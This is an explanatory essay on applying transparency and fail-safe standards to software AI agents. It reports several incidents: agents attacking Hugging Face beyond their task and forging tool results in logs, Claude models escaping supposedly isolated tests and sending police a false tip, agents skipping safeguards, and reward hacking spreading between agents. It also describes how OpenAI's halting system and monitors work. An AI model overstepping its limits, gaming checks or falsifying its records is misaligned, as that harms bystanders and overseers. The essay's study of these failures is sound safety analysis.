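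The problem also arises in robots, some of which now run on models that write out reasoning before they move. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) explains that proving the reasoning caused the movement requires altering the written reasoning and seeing whether the movement changes. Such a robot would have the same difficulty with 7001's level 4 as the release agent.

### The Hugging Face investigation

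In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much an investigator can learn from unusually full records. Two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted.

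The investigators could establish the main facts fairly well from the records. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. To check how complete their transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

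As delivered, the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so they lacked the dated and timed entries that IEEE 7001 requires at investigator level 2. The investigators had to reconstruct the missing times, and OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so that they could check their method.

In at least 96 transcripts, agents had also interfered with the system that ran their tool calls, so the transcript showed a false result that the recorded command hadn't produced. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Because even an exact log would copy a forged result, investigators of the release agent would need a second record that the agent can't access, such as the live system's own list of deployments.

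The agents' motives were harder to establish. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, graded by a program called the "scorer", and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. METR had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and label the reasons they expressed.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
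| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer. The hedge is appropriate because the investigators didn't have time to inspect the labels carefully, and many agents had several overlapping reasons. The labels also describe what the agents wrote, which may have left out what actually led them to act. One researcher suggested that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed each other's requests, but the investigation didn't cover that question.

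The best way to test a motive would have been to rerun some decisions with one thing changed, for example without the message board. METR couldn't do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI, perhaps sensibly, had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

The written reasoning was much better evidence of what the agents had taken into account. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). Several others also noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on. This makes it hard to argue that the agents had simply misunderstood their instructions. METR also found that agents tried to falsify records of their actions but seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning, which makes the reasoning somewhat more credible.

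An agent's written reasoning can therefore help catch misconduct even if it doesn't reliably show why the agent acted. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI believes its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the activity if the system had been running. Monitoring only requires the text to contain a warning sign, whereas level 4 of IEEE 7001 requires the reason for the decision.

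### Over-trust in explanations

In their warning about overconfidence, Winfield and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues that found the effect with tools for explaining a machine-learning model. Winfield and colleagues connect the effect with automation bias, the tendency to put unwarranted trust in automated systems.

Language models may make the problem worse because their explanations are fluent and detailed whether or not they are true. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers added the hint "the answer is 4" to a trigonometry problem. The model wrote a derivation that used invented arithmetic to reach 4, and its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. A student who didn't already know the answer would probably have found the derivation convincing.

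Experts can also mistake a model's written reasoning for an account of how the model worked. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about written reasoning, and found that 217 relied on it as such an account. So did 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous systems. These figures are rough because a language model classified the papers, but the practice seems common in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

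METR's investigators knew about the danger but couldn't avoid it entirely. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model produced over a thousand pages of analysis and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators caught that example but expected they had missed others.

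None of this evidence shows how a receptionist reacts when an agent explains an outage. The release agent's users would probably be less able than METR's investigators to check an explanation, because clinic staff who ask why the agent acted get one confident paragraph and usually have no log to compare it with. The company could reduce the risk of misleading them by showing the relevant log entries beside each answer and labelling the rest as the model's interpretation.

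### Levels met in substance and levels met in form

A language-model agent can give users and investigators the information that most of the lower levels for those groups are meant to provide. It can also formally meet the levels that require reasons by producing the right kind of text, but the reasons it gives may be wrong.

| Group and level | How an agent can meet it | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
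| Users 1 and 2 (manual, interactive guide) | In substance | People can write and check these without relying on the model's account of itself |
| Users 3 ("why?") | Mostly in form | The answer is a later explanation, the weakest of the three records |
| Users 4 ("what if?") | In substance, if the company runs the case | Thirty trial runs show how often the agent does something; a verbal prediction alone doesn't |
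| Users 5 (continuous, adaptive explanation) | Mostly in form | It has the same weakness as level 3, more often |
| Investigators 1 and 2 (recording, timed log) | In substance | Code can copy inputs, commands and actions, if the agent can't alter the record |
| Investigators 3 (standard format, decisions) | In substance, given a suitable format | A decision to deploy appears as a tool call |
| Investigators 4 (reasons for decisions) | Mostly in form | Prior reasoning can omit or misstate the cause |
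| Investigators 5 (tools to visualise the log) | Only as well as level 4 | The levels are cumulative, and a clear display of a wrong reason is still wrong |

A company can do better than "mostly in form" for some decisions. If code in the deployment tool blocks an update because clinics are open, the log can correctly record that rule as the reason, since the rule caused the block. For the model's own decisions, the company could save the full input and arrange with the developer to keep the model version available for a fixed period, say two years. The log would then contain a proposed reason and the means to test it.

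An assessor could check both arrangements with a yes-or-no test, but the 2021 outline of level 4 includes neither. An agent that only saved its own reasoning could therefore receive the same grade as one whose reasons an investigator could test.

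## Whether a software agent has a safe state

Good records help people find out why the release agent broke a booking page, but they don't shorten the outage. To shorten it, the agent needs a safe state, a condition it can stay in without unacceptable risk of harm. People disagree about whether a software agent has one.

A robot vacuum cleaner that gets lost in a hospital corridor can stop and will usually do no harm until someone collects it. If an engineer stops the release agent at a random moment, it may leave behind a half-finished change to the clinics' data, a lock that keeps receptionists from editing a booking, and a misleading email in 40 inboxes. Sceptics conclude that stopping a software agent doesn't make it safe. Optimists reply that engineers can save an exact copy of a software system and return to it later, which they can't do with a robot's physical surroundings.

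The model is easy to stop because it does nothing between calls. The live system and the inboxes are harder to make safe, so whether the agent has a safe state depends on what it was doing when it stopped.

### Which actions the company can undo

An action is reversible if the company can restore the earlier condition. It is compensable if the company can't restore that condition but can make up for the harm, such as by rebooking a patient. If the company can do neither, the action is irreversible.

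| Action by the release agent | Class | What remains after the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editing code in the repository | Reversible | Nothing, because the repository keeps every earlier version |
| Deploying a version that doesn't change stored data | Mostly reversible | Appointments that patients gave up trying to book during the outage |
| Deploying a version that rewrites stored bookings | Compensable | Bookings made since the change, which someone has to convert or re-enter |
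| Emailing a clinic wrong advice | Compensable | Whatever the clinic did before it read the correction |
| Emailing one clinic's patient names to another | Irreversible | The recipients have seen the names |

An action can become less reversible as time passes. One minute after the agent rewrites the stored bookings, the company can restore a backup and lose almost nothing. If patients make 300 new bookings over the morning, restoring the same backup would erase them. An email is fully reversible only until it leaves the outbox. Designers can therefore often make an action safer by delaying its last step.

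Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, recommends building reversibility into an agent's tools. One example is an agent that manages the batteries of an electric vehicle fleet. The agent may reduce a vehicle's power, because an operator can undo that, but only within fixed limits. If any check fails, a supervising program takes no action, gives a short explanation and passes the case to a person. This is a reasonable default, but it is safe only if the person responds in time, because an overheating battery may keep heating up in the meantime.

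### Fail-safe behaviour for the release agent

The company needs a different fallback for each kind of action. The design below keeps the outage monitor from the earlier example.

| Action | Trigger | Fallback | Who is told | Condition for restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing code | The agent edits files unrelated to the bug, or reaches its limit on steps | Discard the edits and let the agent only read | The engineer on duty, the next morning | The engineer has read the log and corrected the instructions or the task |
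| Deploying without changing stored data | Three test bookings fail in a row | Restore the old version and block further deployments | The engineer at once; clinics if the outage passes five minutes | The engineer has found the cause, and the new version works in a copy of the system |
| Deploying with changes to stored data | The change stops halfway, or the number of bookings differs before and after | Stop new bookings, then undo the change or finish it by a plan written beforehand | The engineer, the manager of the live system and every affected clinic | The numbers match, and the manager approves |
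| Sending email | The agent sends too fast, or a message names a patient of another clinic | Freeze the outbox and revoke the agent's mail password | The engineer; a person contacts anyone who received a bad message | A person has checked every held message |

The third row is the hardest because stopping in the middle is worse than either finishing or going back. The company can avoid most such cases by letting the model start a change to stored data but having ordinary code in the deployment tool carry it out. The tool would run the whole change as a transaction, which either completes or leaves the data as it was, even if someone halts the model during the change.

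The agent's lock on a booking should similarly expire after a short time, such as a minute, unless the agent renews it, so that a halted agent can't block a receptionist for long. But a slow agent may also lose its lock and then overwrite the receptionist's edit, so the database should reject any change made under an expired lock.

An agent that stopped after sending 12 of 30 emails may begin again from the first when it restarts. Nowaczyk suggests idempotency keys, which are unique labels on requests that let a tool detect and ignore repeats. The approval for the original deployment may also have lapsed during the halt, so the tool should check it again before acting.

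### How much an agent can do before it stops

A fallback takes time to work, and a fast agent can do a lot in that time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output in the company's own research systems within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI repeats the figure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) explains how the system stops a job. Monitoring models inspect the working model's reasoning and actions, and if they find a serious problem, they send the job's number to the central system. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. A cache, which temporarily stores earlier permissions, delays the refusal, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If the central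 system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests.

Suppose the release agent has started sending a wrong email to every customer at 200 a minute, a rate chosen only for illustration. In 35 seconds it sends

200 × 35/60 ≈ 117 emails.

That counts only the time after someone has decided to stop the agent. The full number is

emails sent = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt).

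Deciding whether to halt an agent can take much longer than halting it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that, under a rule OpenAI announced in August 2026, the company halts a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about it was false. If the scheduling company copied that rule and let its agent keep running during those 30 minutes, the agent could send 6,000 more emails. The company would gain much more from pausing the agent before investigating than from cutting the 35 seconds to zero.

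The company can also limit the agent to one email every three minutes, which would keep the total to about 10 under a 30-minute rule. Alternatively, the outbox could hold each message for 35 minutes, so that a halt within that time would stop them all. Clinics need to hear about an outage sooner, so outage notices could skip the wait if they used fixed text that the model can't change.

Both measures have to work outside the model. Refusing the model's next request doesn't cancel a tool call that is already running, and a single call could put 500 messages in the outbox, so the halt has to freeze the outbox too. It should also cut off the agent's access, because a model may ignore an instruction to stop. OpenAI's system covers research work rather than customers' agents, so the scheduling company would have to build its own.

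### When the protection itself fails

Fallbacks depend on other services, such as the one that saves the old version before a deployment. If that service fails, a careful agent should stop or find an equally safe alternative. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when such a service fails.

The researchers wrote 12 tasks in which an agent had to take a protective step before a sensitive one, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a file before uploading it, or validating its access before querying a database. Seven models attempted the tasks: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen Plus and Qwen Max. In some runs everything worked, in some the researchers injected random faults, and in others they made the protective service fail. They judged the 756 runs by what happened to the files, uploads and databases,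 and ignored the agents' reports.

A "security downgrade" here means that the agent met a fault and then performed the sensitive step without the required protection.

| Condition | Downgrades after a fault | All runs without the required protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No faults | – | 33.5% |
| Random faults | 9 of 247 (3.6%) | 37.2% |
| Faults in the protective service | 41 of 249 (16.5%) | 49.4% |

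The agent still completed the task in 39 of the 50 downgrades (78%). Ma and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with four of the models, in which the agent did so in 284 of 314 downgrades (about 90%).

Task success hides these failures because a protective step usually doesn't affect the result. An edited file looks the same with or without a backup. If the release agent can't save the old version and deploys anyway, the new booking page will probably work, and the company's dashboard will show another successful deployment. Nobody will notice that the fail-safe mechanism is useless until a fault weeks later makes the outage monitor try to restore the missing copy.

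Telling the agent about the failure didn't reliably help. Downgrades were about as common whether the service reported a failure, an incomplete step or an unknown result. In 68 runs, agents kept planning unprotected operations after a tool gave them authentic evidence that the protection was missing. DeepSeek V4 Pro downgraded more often after repeated failures, in 7 of 36 runs after one injected failure and 20 of 36 after three, but Qwen Plus showed no such pattern.

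The figures vary too much between models to predict how the release agent would behave. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs where the protective service failed. GPT-4.1 mini had no downgrades, but only because it skipped the protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs. Several of the models are also old by late 2026. Still, the 33.5% in the first row is a warning that an agent may omit a safeguard even when the safeguard works.

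In another 864 runs, again with four models, Ma and colleagues tested a gate outside the model that blocked any sensitive operation without valid evidence of protection. All 97 losses of protection occurred in runs without the gate. A correctly built gate should prevent such losses, so task completion is the more interesting result. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 when the gate also guided it towards approved alternatives. With the same guidance, DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 tasks to 35 of 35.

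For the release agent, this suggests giving the deployment tool a second approved way to save the old version. If a failed backup service blocks every urgent fix, an engineer will eventually turn the block off.

The gate also has to check permissions at the time of each action. In scripted tests, a version that relied on permissions from the start of the session allowed all 112 operations whose authority had since changed or could no longer be confirmed, while a version that checked again before each operation rejected them all. The gate protects only the operations that engineers have connected to it, so an agent with another route to the live system could bypass it.

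### A harness that counts approvals

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) takes a more mathematical approach, with a release agent as its main example. It represents the agent's work as a Petri net, a diagram of places and transitions. Places hold marks, which stand for things like an unused approval. Transitions stand for actions or events, and each one removes marks from some places and adds marks to others. A deployment that needs an approval mark can't happen without one.

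The rule for approvals is simple arithmetic:

unused approvals = initial approvals + approvals given − deployments ≥ 0.

Because a deployment uses up its mark, the agent can't use one approval twice. A mark can also carry a digital fingerprint of the approved version, so the agent can't use the approval to deploy a different version.

Whenever the model proposes a tool call, the harness makes four checks:

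1. It matches the proposal to an action in the net. A proposal that matches nothing fails.
2. A validator checks the details that the net doesn't represent, for example whether an address is on a permitted list.
3. The harness checks that the net holds the marks the action needs.
4. A supervisor checks that the action can't lead to a forbidden condition.

If the proposal passes all four, the harness runs the tool and updates the marks. Otherwise it returns an error, and the model can try something else.

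Engineers compute the supervisor beforehand. They list every condition the net can reach and remove the forbidden ones. Then they remove any condition from which the agent could never finish, or from which an event the harness can't refuse, such as a new incident, would lead to a removed condition. They repeat this until no more conditions need removing. The supervisor permits only actions that stay within the remaining set. This set plays the same role as Ω<sub>safe</sub> at the Large Hadron Collider.

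In the release example, the forbidden condition is publishing a version during a freeze, a period after an incident when the company allows no releases. In the first realistic design, the servers finish a rollout on their own once it has started. If an incident occurs before the rollout finishes, nothing can prevent a forbidden release. The calculation therefore removes every condition in which a rollout is under way, and the supervisor has to refuse all deployments, which is safe but useless.

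Gu and Zhu solve the problem by splitting the rollout into two phases. The servers first stage the new version, preparing it without showing it to customers. A separate action then publishes it, and the harness can block that action. If an incident occurs after staging, the version stays unpublished until the freeze ends. The new net has 32 reachable conditions, and all except the two forbidden ones are safe. This is the best answer to the sceptics, because the first design had no safe condition during a rollout and the engineers created one by adding a step.

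Gu and Zhu also consider what an agent does after a refusal. It may ask again, and each attempt uses a model call. If an agent that has run the tests asks to deploy 90% of the time instead of running the required security scan, it will receive nine refusals on average before it proposes the scan. The harness can reduce the wasted calls by making the agent run the scan first. In the release example, this is worthwhile if the probability of a premature request is above 43/60, or about 72%.

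Gu and Zhu tested the harness in a simulation against hidden instructions to deploy immediately, running 10,000 episodes at each attack rate. No unauthorised deployments occurred with the harness. With a classifier designed to recognise malicious requests, about 15% of episodes included an unauthorised deployment even without an attack, because the simulated agent sometimes tried to deploy too early for innocent reasons. The simulation used a script instead of a language model, so it confirms the harness's logic but doesn't show how often a real model would follow a hidden instruction, or whether it would stop trying after a refusal.

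The harness controls which actions happen, in what order and how often, but the net doesn't represent most of their content. An approved version may contain a malicious change that the reviewer missed, and a permitted email may contain a patient's name. The validator in the second check might catch some of these, but Gu and Zhu don't analyse it. The email that persuades a clinic to withdraw a genuine bug report could pass all four checks.

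The mathematical guarantee also depends on the net matching the real system. The company has to start with correct marks, translate every tool call correctly and list every unsafe condition. It must also report outside events promptly and leave the agent no way around the harness. Gu and Zhu give the example of a harness that translates a command to delete the production database as one that deletes a test copy. They think errors are most likely in this translation step in practice.

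### Restricted modes and assumed isolation

A simpler idea is to remove an agent's more dangerous abilities when something goes wrong. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes this as part of a broad governance framework. When monitoring detects a problem, the agent switches to a read-only or search-only mode, and the operator quarantines any tool or data involved. More serious problems lead to stronger responses, from slowing down particular tool calls to pausing the agent, isolating it from sensitive resources and shutting it down permanently.

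Read-only mode is probably the closest thing the release agent has to a safe state. The agent could still read bug reports and suggest fixes to the engineer, but it couldn't deploy or send anything. Switching modes doesn't complete or undo what the agent has already started, so the company would still need the transaction in the deployment tool.

Khan and colleagues also want operators to promise a maximum time to halt. In their example, a hospital's agent must stop within 200 milliseconds of trying to open a record without consent, with at least 99.9% reliability. At 200 emails a minute, 200 milliseconds is less than the time between two emails. Demonstrating that reliability would take about 3,000 successful halts in a row, as with the mine drone's fallback.

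| Approach | Response to a problem | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gate with approved alternatives (Ma and colleagues) | Blocks the unprotected action and suggests another route | 864 runs comparing it with other arrangements, using four language models |
| Petri-net harness (Gu and Zhu) | Refuses actions that are out of order or could lead to a forbidden condition | A proof that depends on stated assumptions, and a simulation with a scripted agent |
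| Restricted modes (Khan and colleagues) | Limits the agent to reading or searching, then pauses, isolates or shuts it down | A plan for 50 to 100 test scenarios, with no results |

All three approaches rely on a boundary that the agent can't cross, and a company can be wrong about where that boundary is. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during supposedly isolated tests. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A safe state that depends on isolation therefore fails if nobody checks the isolation, and relying on the model to notice the problem is unwise.

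The release agent's company faces a smaller version of this risk when it tests the agent in a copy of the scheduling system with outgoing email switched off. Before each test, a program should try, from inside the copy, to send a message to an outside address and to reach the live system. If either attempt succeeds, the test shouldn't start.

### What agents need beyond IEEE 7009

IEEE 7009's general approach works reasonably well for software agents. A company that applied its ideas of anomalous behaviour, acceptable risk and responsible stakeholders would end up with something like a table of triggers, fallbacks and people to notify. P7009.1, the planned extension, could add rules about who may stop and restart the agent.

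A version of the standard for agents would have to go further, because an agent has dozens of possible stopping points and only some are safe. It could require the company to classify every tool call by whether its effects can be undone, and to add a step before each irreversible call where ordinary code can refuse it. It could also limit how much harm the agent can do before a halt takes effect, measured in emails or bookings as well as in seconds. An assessor could check each of these requirements with yes-or-no questions.

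The evidence from Ma and colleagues also supports requiring the company to disable each protective service in turn, run the agent and count how often it carries on without protection. Counting completed tasks would miss most of these cases.

Even an agent that met all these requirements would enter its safe state only after something triggered the fallback, and a misleading email may never trigger it.

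## Which system is assessed, and who must be informed

If the release agent sends a clinic a misleading email, the clinic will ask the scheduling company to explain it. The company may not be able to, because it only wrote the instructions and set the permissions. An AI developer supplied the model, a vendor supplied the control loop, and other firms run the email service and the servers.

IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7009 both assume that there is a system to assess and someone responsible for it. Sceptics argue that an agent made of several firms' products has no fixed boundary, especially as any of them can change suddenly. Supporters can reply that most modern products contain other firms' parts. Winfield and colleagues assessed the teddy bear RoboTED as one system, even though its speech recognition and chatbot run in the cloud.

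RoboTED, a teddy bear with a chatbot, is a fair precedent, but the published outline of its assessment doesn't name the firm that runs the chatbot or cover what happens if that firm replaces the chatbot. The bear's conversation could then change completely while its manual and safety certificate stayed the same.

### Who holds the evidence

No single firm holds all the evidence that the five stakeholder groups might need about the release agent.

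| Stakeholder group | Held by the scheduling company | Held by others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | The instructions, and a copy of the scheduling system for trying out "what if?" questions | The developer knows when the model's behaviour is about to change |
| General public | The wording of emails, and a list of the data the agent reads | The developer and vendor know how long they keep that data |
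| Safety certifiers | Tests of the assembled agent | The vendor has the loop's source code; the developer has the training data and its own tests of the model |
| Accident investigators | The log | The developer may have the raw reasoning and the old model; the email service has delivery records |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Its own risk assessment and contracts | Each supplier has records of its own quality management |

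Safety certifiers have the hardest job because neither the model's developer nor the company deploying the agent can examine all of it. The developer can't test the assembled agent because it doesn't know what permissions the company granted, and the company can't examine the model's training data.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split in HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where businesses build agents by filling in templates. HubSpot can't anticipate every use of its platform, and its customers can't inspect the underlying model. The platform also chooses automatically from OpenAI's models, so a business may not know which model its agent was using at a given time.

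### What a model update does to an assessment

Suppose the company has closed the gaps in its System Transparency Assessment by writing a manual, recording its tests, adding a line to every email that identifies the sender as software, and logging which instructions are in force. The developer then replaces the model with a new version under the same name.

The line in the emails still works because ordinary code adds it, and the log still records every input and tool call. But the manual may now be wrong about what the agent does when a clinic reports a fault at 2 a.m., and the test records describe an earlier version of the agent.

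The standard requires information to be truthful, and an outdated manual may not be, so an assessor would be wrong to give the agent the same levels as before just because the manual and test records exist. The company could prevent this mistake by listing in the assessment the version of every part and the parts each result depends on. If the model were then replaced, the results for users and certifiers would be invalid until someone had checked them again, but the result for the log would stand.

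The company needs about 300 test emails in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the agent names another clinic's patient in fewer than 1 in 100, by the same arithmetic as for the mine drone's fallback. Results from the old model don't count towards the 300, so the company has to repeat the tests after each update. If the developer updates the model every month without notice, the company will often be running an agent that nobody has tested.

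### What developers disclose

The AI Agent Index is probably the best public record of what agent developers disclose. The 2025 edition covers 30 prominent agents, with 45 fields of information on each. Seven researchers filled in the fields from public sources, and at least one other researcher checked each entry. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields.

The gaps were worst on safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. That count may be too high. Staufer and colleagues list Claude Code as one of four agents with their own system card (a developer's report on testing), but its entry cites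 the card for the model Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on misuse of agents.

None of these counts is an IEEE 7001 level, though some are related to one.

| Finding in the Index | Nearest levels in IEEE 7001 | Why it doesn't settle the level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 of 30 agents have no documented default for disclosing that they are AI | Public, level 1 | The agent may identify itself anyway, or the business using it may add a notice |
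| 25 of 30 have no published internal safety results | Certifiers, level 1 and above | A developer can show certifiers documents that it doesn't publish |
| 10 of 30 show users detailed traces of actions and reasoning | Investigators, levels 2 to 4 | A trace on a screen may lack dates or disappear later, and the reasoning may be wrong |

Staufer and colleagues summarise the first finding by writing that most agents "do not disclose their AI nature" by default. This claim goes further than their evidence, because they looked for documentation and didn't test how the agents behaved. They did find that business platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers, so the scheduling company can't assume that a supplier has dealt with it.

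The Index is also relevant to IEEE 7009 because four agents that can run by themselves, including Breeze, had no documented way for a user to stop them. They may have an undocumented stop button, but a buyer would be right to ask whether they do.

The Index describes agents as they were on 31 December 2025 and leaves out specialised and internal ones, so it wouldn't cover the release agent. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments. If prominent researchers get so few answers, a small company may also struggle to get them, although a paying customer has more leverage.

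### People who never chose to deal with an agent

Level 1 for the public requires a system to identify itself. An incident in 2026 shows why this matters to people with no connection to the agent or its operator.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases where Claude models exploited software flaws, got around data restrictions, or submitted sensitive forms on real websites. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test that required it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

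The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

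The tip did little damage because the site's records marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic described the impact of all the cases it had found as minimal. But the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic had developed the model, written the instructions and run the test, so it was plainly the responsible party. Unclear boundaries between suppliers therefore don't explain why it failed to prevent the tip, or why almost 12 weeks passed before the police heard about it.

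A notice in the tip, such as "An AI system wrote this during a test", would have prevented most of the potential harm. Software outside the model could add such a notice to every form, or block forms. Either measure is safer than a list of prohibited actions, which may have gaps.

An agent can also identify itself to the website's server. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents had published stable technical identifiers that websites could check, while six deliberately resembled an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could confirm where they came from. A police site could use the signature to filter out agents. It's less clear whether a signature would count towards level 1, since IEEE 7001 excludes transparency between systems and a detective reading the tip wouldn't see it.

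Identification also doesn't cover what happens afterwards. In the 2021 outline, even the higher levels for the public don't require operators to tell outsiders about a mistake. An agent could reach those levels even if its operator took 81 days to report a false tip. A version of the standard for agents could require operators to state how often they check for unintended contact with outsiders and how soon they notify the people affected. The scheduling company could use a few lines of code to search its log every week for emails to non-customers.

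The White House now requires AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). Such a rule may not help bystanders much, because a false tip isn't clearly a security incident and a report to the government might not reach the people affected.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The release agent works alone, but many companies run teams of agents that read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it, spreads through such teams. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with the designs and predictions fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents. That total counts model sessions, so an agent that worked for three rounds counts three times.

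Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited agents from bypassing tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An honest agent either submitted code that failed or reported the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code to return the wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which was usually marked "accepted" or "rejected".

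| Situation | Agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| On a new problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| On a new problem with an empty record, after seeing an empty record | 32% |

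In the first round of one team experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it. A small edit to the instructions can therefore greatly change an agent's behaviour, so it should trigger new tests, as a model update does.

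Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In a comparison of models, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat, and 86% did when it held one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

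Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% were cheating after three rounds.

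Cheating did not always spread. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in the teams that companies run.

### Whether assessing agents one by one would reveal the spread

A System Transparency Assessment of a single agent would miss this problem. It checks for features such as manuals and logs, which don't change when the agent sees a teammate cheat. A certifier who tested how the agent behaves on its own would find a cheating rate of about 7% and have no reason to expect 94%.

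Vaid concludes that evaluations should let agents see the graded work of other agents. A certifier could test a single live agent by giving it a planted record of such work, as Vaid did in many of the experiments. This would show how easily the agent copies a cheat, but not how far the cheat would spread, which also depends on who reads whose work and whether honest agents can warn the others.

If a company treats a team of agents as one system, IEEE 7001 covers their shared record, but if it treats each agent as a separate system, the standard does not cover what passes between them. A company could avoid awkward questions about these exchanges by defining each agent as its own system.

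A better rule would treat agents as one system if they can read or change each other's work, whatever the company intended. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating.

Suppose the scheduling company ran five release agents on the same code repository. One of them might get a fix accepted by writing code that returned what a faulty test expected, and the others could copy it. The repository is probably a bigger risk than the memory file. When Vaid gave fresh agents only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, 39% cheated, only slightly more than the 32% of agents with no such history.

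Catching the cheat afterwards would help only partly. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before acceptance. The timing matters because, after a warning from an honest agent, 82% of agents cheated if the record already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

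### Making the operator responsible

The best reply to the sceptics is to make the operator responsible for the whole assembled agent. The operator here is the scheduling company, which chose the parts, granted the permissions, signed the contracts with the clinics and can refuse to deploy the agent. If it were responsible, an assessor would have one party to question, and a clinic wouldn't have to work out whether the model or the loop caused an outage.

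Responsibility doesn't give the company information that it lacks, however. It would need certain things from its suppliers, and a fallback if they refused.

| Supplier | What the company needs | What it can do otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Fixed version names, notice before updates, continued access to old versions, results of safety tests on agents, and news of incidents | Test the assembled agent more often and reduce its permissions |
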